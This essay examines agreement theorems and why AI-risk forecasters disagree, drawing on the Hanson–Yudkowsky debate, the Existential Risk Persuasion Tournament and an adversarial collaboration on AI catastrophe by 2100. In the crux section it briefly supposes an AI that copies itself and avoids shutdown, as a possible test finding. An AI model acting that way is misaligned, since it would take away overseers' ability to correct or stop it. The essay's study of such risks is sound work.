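Hanson could reply that these new figures are accidents too, and apply the argument again. Repeating the argument leads to a shared prior only if Ann and Bob eventually agree about where their remaining differences came from. Until they do, it gives each of them a reason to be less confident in a prior that they can't connect to the truth. A duty to doubt your own prior is weaker than a duty to share someone else's, but it is still demanding. People who are very worried or calm about AI because they have always felt that way about technology would have to discount that feeling.

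### Hanson and Yudkowsky on their own disagreement

Hanson faced the problem himself in a long public dispute with Eliezer Yudkowsky about AI, known as the AI FOOM debate. "FOOM" refers to the possibility that an AI could improve itself very rapidly. The collected debate includes two posts by Yudkowsky on disagreement, *True Sources of Disagreement* and *The Mechanics of Disagreement*. The first, published on 8 December 2008, gives his guesses about the debate's key sticking points, which exchanging probabilities alone would not have identified.

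Hanson and Yudkowsky also differ about priors. Hanson is suspicious of priors that came from an arbitrary process. Yudkowsky holds that every justification has to stop somewhere, so finding bias in the process that produced a prior isn't automatically a reason to give it up. He also thinks that people with strong enough reasons can trust them even when most others disagree. On AI risk, Hanson's view would push people with unusual estimates towards everyone else's, while Yudkowsky's would let them keep their estimates if they thought their reasons were strong enough.

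In *Disagreement Debate Status?*, Hanson asked his blog's readers how reluctant people should be to disagree knowingly. One commenter accepted Aumann's theorem and concluded that people systematically overestimate their ability to judge who is more rational. Another thought persistent disagreement showed only that people have goals other than truth, which was already well known. The first commenter added that the debate had not settled what people should do when they find that they disagree. Cowen and Hanson offer no general rule either. They suggest disagreeing only with people who show more signs of self-deception than you do, such as unwillingness to consider contrary arguments, but they warn that self-deceived people would pick whichever signs favoured them.

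## Do people who exchange probabilities converge?

The agreement theorems describe ideal reasoners, but researchers can compare them with what ordinary people do. The comparison is clearest in a laboratory, where an experimenter can give everyone the same prior and calculate what perfect Bayesians would say. Nobody can do that for people who disagree about AI risk, but the Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought such people together and compared their probabilities before and after.

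### A common prior in the laboratory

McKelvey and Page (1990), in *Public and Private Information*, tested a process similar to the posterior dialogue. In their theoretical model, each person starts with some private information and acts on it. Everyone then sees a statistic that summarises the group's actions, updates on it and acts again. This continues until nobody has anything left to learn, and perfect Bayesians eventually pool all their information.

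A summary is harder to interpret than a list of individual answers. In an invented example, three people start at 50% on a claim, and each gets an independent clue that is right three times out of four. Each person says 75% if their clue supports the claim and 25% if it counts against it, but they hear only the average of the three answers.

| Clues that support the claim | Average they hear | What all three should say next |
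|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 96% |
| 2 | 58% | 75% |
| 1 | 42% | 25% |
| 0 | 25% | 4% |

Each average corresponds to a different number of supportive clues, so a single announcement is enough to pool all the evidence. The right response is always more extreme than the average, so three people who simply moved to the average would agree but waste much of their evidence.

McKelvey and Page found that their model roughly predicted what people did. However, people made less efficient use of the public statistic than perfect Bayesians would have, and they pooled only part of their information. (Anyone who wants the exact figures should also read Hanson's *Correction to McKelvey and Page* (1996), which is two pages long.)

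Different priors probably don't explain this shortfall, because the experiment gave everyone the same prior. People may just have found the inferences difficult. But even a perfect Bayesian would do worse among ordinary people. Suppose that in the invented case two people say 75% and the third, who has ignored a clue, says 50%. The average is 67%, halfway between the averages for two and three supportive clues. A listener who hears only the average can't tell whether the ignored clue was supportive, which would make the pooled posterior 96%, or unfavourable, which would make it 75%.

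### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute's first attempt with real disputes was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were *superforecasters*, people selected for a strong record on earlier forecasting questions. The others were experts in fields related to the tournament's risks, which included AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics.

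According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants deliberated in four stages. The institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for persuasive written rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The second reward gave them a reason to share what they knew, whereas a contest for accuracy alone might have encouraged them to keep it to themselves.

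The experts and superforecasters ended far apart on AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert gave a 3% probability of human extinction due to AI by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. The experts also gave higher probabilities of extinction from other causes, including nuclear war and biological risks, but the difference was much larger for AI.

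Avital Morris and her colleagues at the institute write that they had expected deliberation and argument to bring the two groups to similar probabilities. But on the questions where participants had disagreed most at the start, including extinction due to AI, they disagreed nearly as much at the end. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) likewise reports "minimal convergence" over the whole tournament, with the largest disagreement about AI.

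Participants in the tournament exchanged arguments as well as probabilities, writing more than five million words of reasoning and discussion across all its questions. It was therefore not a clean test of whether people converge by exchanging probabilities alone. A cleaner test would let some people see only each other's probabilities while others described their evidence, and then compare how far each group's probabilities moved.

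Ideal reasoners who share a prior, and know that they do, would agree whether they exchanged probabilities or described everything they had seen. The tournament's participants did a good deal of both and barely changed their probabilities. The result still counts against the view that exchanging probabilities is enough to produce agreement about AI risk, but it gives little support to the view that describing the evidence would be enough.

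### How the near-term forecasts turned out

Listeners who don't know a speaker's prior can sometimes use the speaker's track record instead. The tournament's shorter-range questions provided such a record. By mid-2025, 38 of them had resolved, and the institute scored the forecasts people had made in 2022. If one group had clearly done better, the other would have had a reason to take the first group's long-range forecasts more seriously.

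The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about existential risk. Short-range accuracy therefore doesn't help a reader choose between 3% and 0.38%.

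On the questions that resolved, the median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation. But there was only weak evidence that these medians beat a simple rule predicting no change, and they did not beat a rule that extended existing trends. The institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Success on such questions is weak evidence that forecasters can foresee an unprecedented catastrophe.

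Superforecasters predicted that an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. Both dates were too late, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. The experts' closer prediction counts slightly in their favour, but predicting the pace of AI progress in mathematics is a different task from predicting whether AI will kill everyone.

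The two groups had made similar forecasts on many of the short-range questions, so the answers to those questions couldn't show who was right about extinction. If both groups give an event a probability of 30%, its occurrence has a likelihood ratio of 1 between their views, which means it favors neither. Morris and her colleagues conclude that at least some of the questions failed as early indicators of existential risk.

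These scores also measure forecasts from 2022, not what the same people believe now. Someone can miss a prediction, conclude that AI is progressing faster than they thought, and still consider extinction very unlikely. To find out whether the groups had moved closer on extinction, the institute would have to ask them again.

### A smaller group with more time

In April and May 2023, the institute organised an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics who had put the chance of extinction due to AI below 1% in the tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The other 11 participants, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well. The organisers expected them to give a probability above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation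 that funded the project, recommended some of them.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

The work took eight weeks. The sceptics first read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be the most important century, along with other material on AI risk. Participants debated on a private forum and every two weeks had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other side. On these calls, they summarised each other's views and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds. Most sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant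 spent 31.

| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

In percentage points, almost all the movement came from the concerned group, whose median fell by 5 points while the sceptics' median rose by 0.02. The two groups moved by more similar amounts in odds, with the concerned group's median falling by a factor of 1.33 and the sceptics' rising by a factor of 1.2. But neither group moved far. The concerned group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 210 times at the end.

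The sceptics' median estimate rose while their mean fell, so the averages don't show a clear direction of movement. The two groups' final estimates didn't overlap, since the highest among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%.

Some participants changed their probabilities for reasons unrelated to the conversation. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were beginning to react to it. Among the concerned participants, six lowered their probabilities and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they had become more hopeful about regulation or about how seriously people were taking the risk. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. A fourth had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans arose, and a fifth had moved some probability from catastrophe to AI taking control without causing one.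 The sixth gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their probabilities, four lowered them, and one only corrected a typing error.

The study had no comparison group that followed the news for eight weeks without talking to the other side. The fall from 25% to 20% therefore more likely overstates than understates how much the concerned group learned from the sceptics.

Perfect Bayesians with a known common prior would be very unlikely to end up like this. By the averaging result in the last section, a sceptic who announces 0.12% could assign at most a 0.6% chance to a listener replying with 20% or more.

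### What kept the two sides apart

The participants largely agreed about whether powerful AI is coming. The organisers defined it as AI that outperforms humans at more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that it would be developed by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. People can therefore nearly agree on how likely AI is to become very capable this century, while their probabilities that it will cause a catastrophe differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

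The two groups disagreed much more about when AI would come to dominate the world. They forecast the year by which AI would be the main force shaping the future, as dominant over people as people were over other animals in 2023. The concerned group's median forecast was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

The two sides were much closer on a question about the next thousand years that covered a wider set of bad outcomes, including large falls in population and very low human well-being. The median concerned participant gave a probability of 40% and the median sceptic gave 30%. So a question about "catastrophe by 2100" makes the sceptics look less worried about AI than they are. One sceptic, whom the report calls Gus, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

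The strict definition of catastrophe explains some, but not most, of the gap. Several sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard. When the organisers asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median rose to 1% and the concerned group's to 32%. The two groups' odds still differed by a factor of nearly 50.

Rosenberg and colleagues identify four expectations behind the remaining disagreement:

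- how long AI will take to far surpass humans at everything relevant
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would be difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics mostly assumed that the world changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from what happened to other species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted evidence of real systems behaving dangerously.

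#### The search for cruxes

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would be settled by 2030. Everyone made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four. For each crux, they estimated how likely it was to happen and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if it did. These answers, together with a person's current probability of catastrophe, imply a likelihood ratio for evidence that nobody has seen yet.

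One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would become more worried if this happened, because it would confirm arguments that had so far been theoretical, and concerned participants would be reassured if it didn't, because years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing. Yet learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

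Rosenberg and colleagues give two invented examples to show how informative the better cruxes were for each side. At least half the participants in each group had a crux roughly this strong. In both examples, the crux has a 20% chance of happening. The likelihood ratios below follow from the probabilities given.

| | Probability of catastrophe now | If the crux happens | Likelihood ratio | If it doesn't | Likelihood ratio |
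|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant | 25% | 6.2% | about 1/5 | 29.7% | about 1.3 |
| Sceptic | 1% | 3.4% | about 3.5 | 0.4% | about 0.4 |

These likelihood ratios are substantial, but the two sides are too far apart for even strong evidence to bring them together. To get from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need more than four conditionally independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 3.5.

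The two sides also wanted different evidence, so a result that settled a question for one would often leave the other's view unchanged. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems trying to gain power in harmful ways. Popular topics of debate, such as AI's effect on the economy over the next few years, were weak cruxes.

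The search may have missed better questions. The organisers also didn't ask for forecasts that assumed more than one crux at a time, so we can't tell from the search what would happen if several surprising things occurred together. People may also have interpreted the same crux differently. If the crux was that an AI resists being shut down, a worried person might imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic might imagine a harmless case that only technically counts.

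### Did the participants try hard enough?

Some readers of the tournament's results thought the participants hadn't engaged seriously enough with the arguments. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggested in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) that many of them had barely encountered the case for AI extinction before. He thought even a smart person probably couldn't absorb it in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Two participants had similar complaints. Damien Laird wrote that comments and messages seemed to fall off as the tournament went on, and Peter McCluskey hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

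The institute designed the adversarial collaboration partly to test these explanations. Each participant spent 25 to 100 hours on essentially one question, with people who knew the case for concern well. In a survey at the end, each side listed the best arguments for the other's view, and these lists largely matched the other side's own. Concerned participants, for example, correctly reported the sceptics' points that extinction would require many things to go wrong and that killing everyone is hard. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this moderate evidence against the idea that participants failed to converge because they hadn't engaged with or understood each other.

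That seems about right. The sceptics typically spent more than twice as long on the project as the concerned participants, but their median moved slightly less, even measured in odds. If too little time had been the main obstacle, one might expect the sceptics to have moved further. But someone can summarise an argument accurately without seeing why others find it convincing. Some participants said that the other side had misunderstood them, and three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group.

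The institute's choice of participants also made convergence less likely. The sceptics had already given a probability below 1% in the tournament, so anyone the tournament had persuaded to go higher couldn't take part as a sceptic. The project therefore shows how hard it is to move people who have already resisted persuasion. People who had thought less about AI risk might well have moved more.

Weak incentives are harder to rule out. The institute paid participants in the collaboration by the hour, for up to ten hours a week, which rewards effort but not accuracy. The tournament did reward accuracy, but nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, as they could for predicting next year's election. Better rewards might still have made people more careful. People who care about their reputation might also be reluctant to abandon a view that their colleagues share.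 Rosenberg and colleagues leave open the possibility that motives other than accuracy played a part.

Limited movement also occurs in disputes about other subjects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and about 41% said it was complicated. Many of these scholars could at least run studies together and learn when each side's theory held, but the participants in the AI project had no experiment that could settle whether there would be a catastrophe by 2100. The subtitle of the journal version of *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025), describes their work as "exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration".

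Participants did expect some people's probabilities to influence them. For each group, one of the most informative cruxes was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. People might follow their peers to fit in, but Rosenberg and colleagues think they would more likely take the change as a sign that surprising new evidence had appeared. The listener in a posterior dialogue reasons the same way. Participants would treat a change of mind by people whose judgment they already trusted as strong evidence, even though eight weeks of hearing the other side's probabilities and arguments had hardly moved them.

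## Which assumptions fail for forecasters of AI risk?

Aaronson lists 14 reasons why people in general might disagree in spite of Aumann's theorem, from vagueness and mistrust to the effort of calculation. He picks the common prior as the assumption that departs most fundamentally from reality. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration lets us check his choice against a real dispute about AI, because its organisers removed several of the usual causes of disagreement. After eight weeks, the odds implied by the two sides' medians, 20% and 0.12%, still differed by a factor of about 210. The failure of an assumption can explain this gap only if it could produce a difference that large between people who were answering the same question and had heard each other's arguments.

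### A shared prior, including the likelihoods

A common prior gives a probability to everything each person might observe, as well as to the claim itself. Two people who share one must agree on how probable a given paper would be if AI is going to cause a catastrophe, and how probable it would be if AI isn't. Starting with the same probability of catastrophe isn't enough. Suppose Ann and Bob both start at 10% and read the same paper. Ann thinks the paper is three times as probable if a catastrophe is coming, while Bob thinks it equally probable either way. She moves to 25% and he stays at 10%. Describing the paper to each other won't bring them closer, because both have read it.

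Small differences of this kind multiply. If Ann's likelihood ratio is 1.7 times Bob's for each of ten conditionally independent pieces of evidence, the ratio of her odds to his grows by a factor of about 200. The difference on any single piece could look minor, such as a ratio of 1.3 for Ann and about 0.76 for Bob.

The collaboration suggests that such differences are real, since the two sides gave different weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. A sceptic may think that clever people could construct a persuasive argument for catastrophe whether or not a catastrophe is coming. For that sceptic, the argument's existence has a likelihood ratio near 1, however well they understand it. This would explain how participants could summarise the other side's arguments accurately and still not change their probabilities.

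More direct evidence comes from what Rosenberg and colleagues call *divergent cruxes*, questions whose answers would widen the expected gap between two people or groups. They found some. But if Ann and Bob agree on how probable each answer is given a catastrophe and given none, neither of them can expect the answer to widen the gap in percentage points. Say that Ann's probability $a$ is higher than Bob's probability $b$. With the same likelihoods, hers will still be at least as high as his whatever the answer turns out to be. She expects her own next probability to average $a$. Because she thinks the claim likelier than he does, she expects the evidence to move him up on average, if it moves him at all. Writing $b'$ for his next probability, the gap she expects is

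$$a-(\text{her expected value of } b')\;\le\; a-b$$

Bob can reason the same way about her lowering her probability. So a divergent crux means the two people disagree about likelihoods. Some divergent cruxes may be noise, since participants spent only about ten minutes on many of these forecasts. The disagreement could also come from evidence that one side still hadn't shared. Even so, divergent cruxes come closer to showing that this assumption fails than any evidence available for the other assumptions.

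Aaronson argues against the assumption of a common prior. He finds it obvious that Sunday school lessons partly set five-year-olds' priors, and that the children aren't updating a shared prior over possible religions. He adds that nothing in physics, evolutionary biology or neuroscience predicts a common prior, and suggests that a person's prior is part of what makes them that person. His example is Shakespeare's Julius Caesar, who dismisses the omens and goes out on the Ides of March because he would no longer be Caesar if he expected to be killed.

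The institute raises a similar possibility about its participants. The sceptics spent more time on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, which may mean they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. Nobody has tested whether such traits affect forecasts of AI risk.

Almost any lasting disagreement can be described afterwards as a difference in priors, so the description is informative only if it identifies what people disagree about. The divergent cruxes and the dispute over multi-step arguments both do this.

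### Knowing what the speaker might have observed

Aaronson writes that messages between people who don't know each other's information partitions are useless, because neither knows how to update on what the other says. His solution, like Aumann's, is to include each person's knowledge in the description of a state. But if Ann's and Bob's brains each store $n$ bits, they would seem to need bigger brains to consider every state the two brains could be in, and Aaronson leaves this difficulty unresolved.

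He expects the problem to be smaller in practice, partly because only a small part of what people know bears on any one topic. He also thinks that beliefs about beliefs are easier to trace than beliefs about the world. Ann may have a good idea why Bob thinks what he does about her opinion of his views, but little idea what evidence shaped those views. In a dispute about AI, she needs to know what that evidence was.

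Ann's probability alone is still useful to a listener who has no evidence. If Bob shares her prior and trusts her reasoning, he can adopt her 20% without knowing what she saw. If he has evidence too, he needs to know how much of it she has already counted. Suppose both started at 1%, and Bob's only evidence is a report with a likelihood ratio of 5, which took him to about 5%. Ann's 20% implies that her evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 25. If that 25 already includes the report's factor of 5, their pooled posterior is 20%. If all her evidence is separate from his, it is about 56%.

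If ignorance of this kind were the main cause of a disagreement, the gap should shrink once people described their evidence. People in the collaboration described theirs for eight weeks, and the gap barely shrank. But some evidence may be impossible to describe. The institute mentions worldviews that are difficult to articulate, and someone who has trained AI systems for ten years may have learned things they couldn't list. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't show that it is true. Such ignorance is a much more plausible cause of disagreement for a newspaper reader who sees only "10%" and doesn't know what the speaker has read.

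### Working out what a number implies

Bob also has to infer what Ann may have seen from her figure of 20%. Doing this precisely over a whole dialogue can take an astronomical amount of calculation, as Aaronson's simulation procedure showed, but a rough version of the first step is easy. Suppose a sceptic at 0.12% believed that a concerned participant shared their prior and reasoned well. The sceptic could see at once that the participant's 20% must reflect strong evidence. A sceptic who reasoned carelessly might end up at 5% or 40%, but would have no reason to stay near 0.12%.

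Participants also seemed able to make this inference when they wanted to, since they expected to learn something if their peers changed their minds. They didn't make the same inference from the other side's numbers, which suggests that they doubted the other side's priors or judgment, not that they couldn't do the calculation. Even the people in McKelvey and Page's laboratory experiment, who underused a public statistic, learned something from it.

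Limited reasoning may matter more for how people respond to arguments. An ideal Bayesian already knows everything that follows from what they know, so an argument that contains no new facts can't change their mind. It can change the minds of real people, because they haven't worked out all the consequences of their beliefs. The participants exchanged arguments as well as facts. Suppose an argument has five steps. Someone who is 90% confident in each step, given the steps before it, is 59% confident in all five. Someone who is 70% confident in each is only 17% confident in all five. The two could have the same evidence and differ only because one has checked the steps more carefully. An observer couldn't easily distinguish this from a disagreement about likelihoods.

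### Percentage points and odds

Aaronson's limit on the number of announcements and the bounds for approximate common knowledge both measure closeness in percentage points. The tournament's median probabilities of extinction due to AI, 3% and 0.38%, agree by a standard of three points, although their odds differ by a factor of about eight.

For an improbable claim, people can often meet such a standard without talking. Suppose Ann and Bob share a prior of 0.3%. Each person's posterior must average 0.3% over everything they might observe, so it has at most a 10% chance of exceeding 3%. The two can be more than three points apart only if at least one is above 3%, which has at most a 20% chance of happening. So before either speaks, there is at least an 80% chance that they are within three points of each other, whatever kind of evidence they have.

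Requiring closer agreement makes the guarantee much weaker. If two people share a prior of 1%, Aaronson's argument guarantees that, with 90% probability, their estimates will be within one percentage point of each other after at most 990 announcements. For a tenth of a point, the limit rises to 99,000.

Whether percentage points or odds matter depends on what people want the number for. A 3% risk justifies spending about eight times as much to remove it as a 0.38% risk does. But one sceptic in the collaboration saw no reason to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, since "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'".

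This weakness in the approximate theorems is certain, because it follows from arithmetic, but it can't have caused anyone to disagree. It makes the tournament's result less of a puzzle for those theorems than it appears. It doesn't do the same for the collaboration, where the medians ended almost 20 points apart. It also doesn't affect Aumann's original theorem, which requires the posteriors to be exactly equal.

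### Numbers that contain other people's numbers

People often form a probability partly by listening to others. This can do a great deal of harm when listeners don't know who has heard whom. Ideal reasoners who do know can fully correct for it.

Suppose four people start at 10%, or odds of 1:9. Ann finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 and moves to 25%. Bob and Carol have no evidence, so they reasonably adopt her figure. Dan hears all three say "25%". If he assumes that each has separate evidence, he multiplies three ratios of 3 to get 27, and his odds become 27:9, or 75%. The right answer is still 25%, because only Ann has found anything. If Ann hears "75%" from Dan and takes it to reflect new evidence with a ratio of 27, she multiplies her own odds of 1:3 by 27 and reaches 90%, even though the group's only evidence is the fairly weak piece she found herself.

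Averaging avoids this explosion but still gives copied opinions too much weight. If a fifth person independently says 5%, averaging that answer with Ann's, Bob's and Carol's gives 20%, while averaging only the two independent opinions gives 15%.

One remedy is to report two numbers. An *independent impression* is what a person would believe without deferring to anyone else's opinion, and an *all-things-considered* belief takes other people's opinions into account. In the example, Bob would say that his independent impression was 10% and that his all-things-considered belief was 25% because of Ann. Dan would then know to count her evidence only once.

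According to *Independent impression*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, the idea goes back to a 2008 blog comment by Rolf Nelson, who complained that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before they factored in the opinions of others. Yudkowsky suggested "independent impression". A year later, in *The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice* (2009), Salamon and Rayhawk recommended distinguishing such impressions from opinions that factor in other people's views, to avoid "circular evidence". They wanted habits that, like hand-washing, would prevent spread without people having to know which of their beliefs were false. They also considered a stricter rule, that people should pass on only what they have checked for themselves, but thought it would have severe drawbacks because people can check so little.

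Hanson liked the proposal but pointed out that evidence can be more or less indirect. If one person has just looked something up in an encyclopedia and another vaguely remembers doing so long ago, it isn't clear whether either has their own impression or a borrowed belief. For P(doom), arguments are probably the hardest cases. Someone who finds a famous researcher's argument convincing may be judging the argument, trusting the researcher, or both.

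*Six Roles for Inclination* considers a person who learns that most experts disagree with them and concludes that the experts are probably right, but still finds their original view convincing. It argues that these leftover inclinations can make groups of inquirers more accurate. The example with Ann and Dan suggests one reason: a group can't combine what its members have noticed if they report only the opinions they have adopted from each other.

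Reporting independent impressions doesn't remove the problems of overlapping evidence and unknown priors.

Deference could produce a very large gap if people listened mainly to their own side. Suppose two groups start with the same odds, but one has evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 and the other has evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/3. Their odds should differ by a factor of 9 before they talk to each other. If everyone counts their own group's evidence three times because colleagues keep repeating it, the factor becomes 729.

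Deference can also narrow a gap. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, the odds fall by a factor of about 3.5 from the inside view to the all-things-considered figure.

The evidence from the collaboration is indirect. Participants expected to follow their peers. The organisers found the concerned group through referrals from Open Philanthropy's staff and the wider effective altruism community, where people are likely to have heard many of the same opinions. This makes double counting plausible, but we can't tell from a single reported probability how much of it a person took from others.

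### Sincerity, trust and the meaning of "catastrophe"

A listener can learn from a forecaster's probability only if the forecaster is sincere and the listener believes that. If forecasters were exaggerating for an audience, their answers should change when nobody could identify them. Rosenberg and colleagues quoted participants anonymously and even converted their spelling to American English. This gave participants less reason to perform for outside readers, though they may still have wanted to stay loyal to their own side. There is little evidence that they were insincere, but we can't rule it out. Distrust of the other side's judgment seems more likely, given how differently participants expected to respond to their peers. But distrust would mainly explain why people ignored each other's numbers, and they also found each other's arguments unconvincing.

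People also have to be estimating the probability of the same event. Aaronson points out that a common prior would ensure this in theory, because it would give a probability to each interpretation of an ambiguous sentence. In practice the organisers had to write a definition of "catastrophe", so different meanings of the word can't explain much of the factor of 210.

A gap that large between figures in newspapers could easily arise because people mean different things by them. The sceptics' median forecast was 0.12% for a catastrophe by 2100 and 30% for a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which is more than a 350-fold difference in odds. That difference is larger than the one between the two sides' answers to the narrower question.

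Even careful definitions leave some room for confusion. One reader who commented on the institute's summary broadly agreed with the concerned group's probabilities, but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. The reader also couldn't tell whether AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future would include people choosing to follow AI advisers that truly served their interests, or people gradually enhancing themselves until they became artificial intelligences. The four-century gap between the two groups' median dates for this event may therefore partly reflect different ideas of what counts as displacement.

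### How much could each failure explain?

The table ranks the failures by how much of the collaboration's final gap each could plausibly explain.

| What fails | Share of the factor of 210 it could explain | Evidence that it failed |
|---|---|---|
| A shared prior, including likelihoods | All of it | Fairly strong |
| Keeping borrowed opinions separate | Possibly most of it | Indirect |
| Sincerity and trust | Unclear | Weak for insincerity, some for distrust |
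| Knowing what others might have observed | Probably little after eight weeks of discussion | Weak |
| Inferring evidence from a number | Little | Mostly from the laboratory |
| Meaning the same event | Little, because the organisers defined it | Some remaining ambiguity |
| Measuring closeness in odds | None | Certain, as a limit of the theorems |

In public exchanges of P(doom), nobody specifies what event the probability refers to, and listeners rarely know what evidence the speaker has seen, so these two failures would move close to the top of the order.

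The first place in the ranking is fairly secure, and it supports Aaronson's choice. The collaboration's design weakened several rival explanations, and the participants' own accounts of why they disagreed fit this one. But it involved only 22 people, whom the organisers had selected because they disagreed, and the institute asks whether a project on another topic would have the same result. Limited reasoning about long arguments could also explain part of the apparent difference in likelihoods.

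The order of the middle rows is closer to a guess. If participants reported their independent impressions separately and the two groups' impressions turned out to be close, there would be a stronger case for ranking deference first than for ranking different priors first.

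## Do the theorems weaken the case for likelihood ratios in AI risk disputes?

The agreement theorems suggest a strong argument against the advice to share likelihood ratios. Ideal reasoners who share a prior, and know that they do, can reach agreement by announcing posteriors, even if, as *The Communication Cost of Agreement* points out, neither has any idea what kind of evidence the other has. A posterior is also short, people need one to make decisions, and they can score it against outcomes. Reporting ratios therefore seems a waste of effort.

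The theorems make likelihood ratios redundant only for people who know each other's priors. A listener who knows the speaker's prior can convert a posterior into a likelihood ratio and back, so either number gives the listener the same information. The theorems therefore give no reason to prefer posteriors.

When people roughly agree on a base rate, a listener can tell from someone's posterior alone how strong their evidence would have to be. Readers of Harms's reply to Bentham's Bulldog discussed someone who claims a 62% chance of being murdered within a year. If the usual risk is 1 in 20,000, this person either has evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than 30,000 or has reasoned badly. There is no agreed base rate for AI catastrophes, so a listener who hears "62%" from an AI researcher can't make the same inference.

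A posterior is also no shorter to state than a total likelihood ratio, since each is one number. A dialogue of posteriors may take many rounds, and after each one the listener has to work out what the speaker must have seen. Giving a separate ratio for each item of evidence does take longer, but a speaker can cover only the three or four items that matter most.

Decisions require posteriors, as the argument says, but Bob's decisions require Bob's posterior, so he needs to know how much Ann's evidence should change it. Ann's posterior matters most to someone who wants to predict what she will do, and even then it can be a poor guide. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had mentioned figures of about 10–25% while their companies kept developing AI. Many decisions also don't depend on a precise figure. In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* (2025),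 Liam Robins, a mathematics student interested in AI policy, told the podcast host Liron Shapira that he would support largely the same policies at 1%, 5% or 15%, including stricter cybersecurity at leading AI companies and public funding for safety research.

Posteriors can be scored against outcomes, which is an advantage for questions about next year but not for human extinction, the claim people most want to argue about.

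### Five ways to report the same opinion

Suppose Ann started at 1% and is now at 20%. Her evidence has a total likelihood ratio of 25, the product of 5 from a public paper and 5 from something she has seen privately. Bob has read the paper, agrees that its ratio is 5, and has already updated on it. He is now at 1%, so he must have started at about 0.2%.

Only Ann's private evidence is new to Bob. Assuming it is conditionally independent of what he already has, it multiplies his odds by 5, from 1:99 to 5:99, or about 4.8%. If he applied her whole ratio of 25, he would count the paper twice and reach 20%. The table shows what he could do with each of five reports from Ann, if he trusts her reasoning.

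| What Ann tells Bob | What he can work out | Where he should end up |
|---|---|---|
| "20%" | Not even whether her evidence favours the claim | Possibly above 1%, possibly below |
| "20%, up from 1%" | Her total ratio is 25 | Between 1% and 20%, depending on how much of her evidence he has already counted |
| "My evidence has a ratio of 25" | The same | The same |
| "5 from that paper, and 5 from something I saw privately" | Which part is new to him | 4.8% |
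| The evidence itself | Whether he agrees with her ratios | 4.8% if he agrees, or 2% if he thinks her private evidence has a ratio of only 2 |

For a single claim that is either true or false, the second and third reports are equally useful to Bob. He also learns what Ann believes from the second, which helps if he wants to predict her behaviour. Neither report shows him the overlap. Of the four reports made up only of numbers and labels, only the itemised one lets him reach 4.8%.

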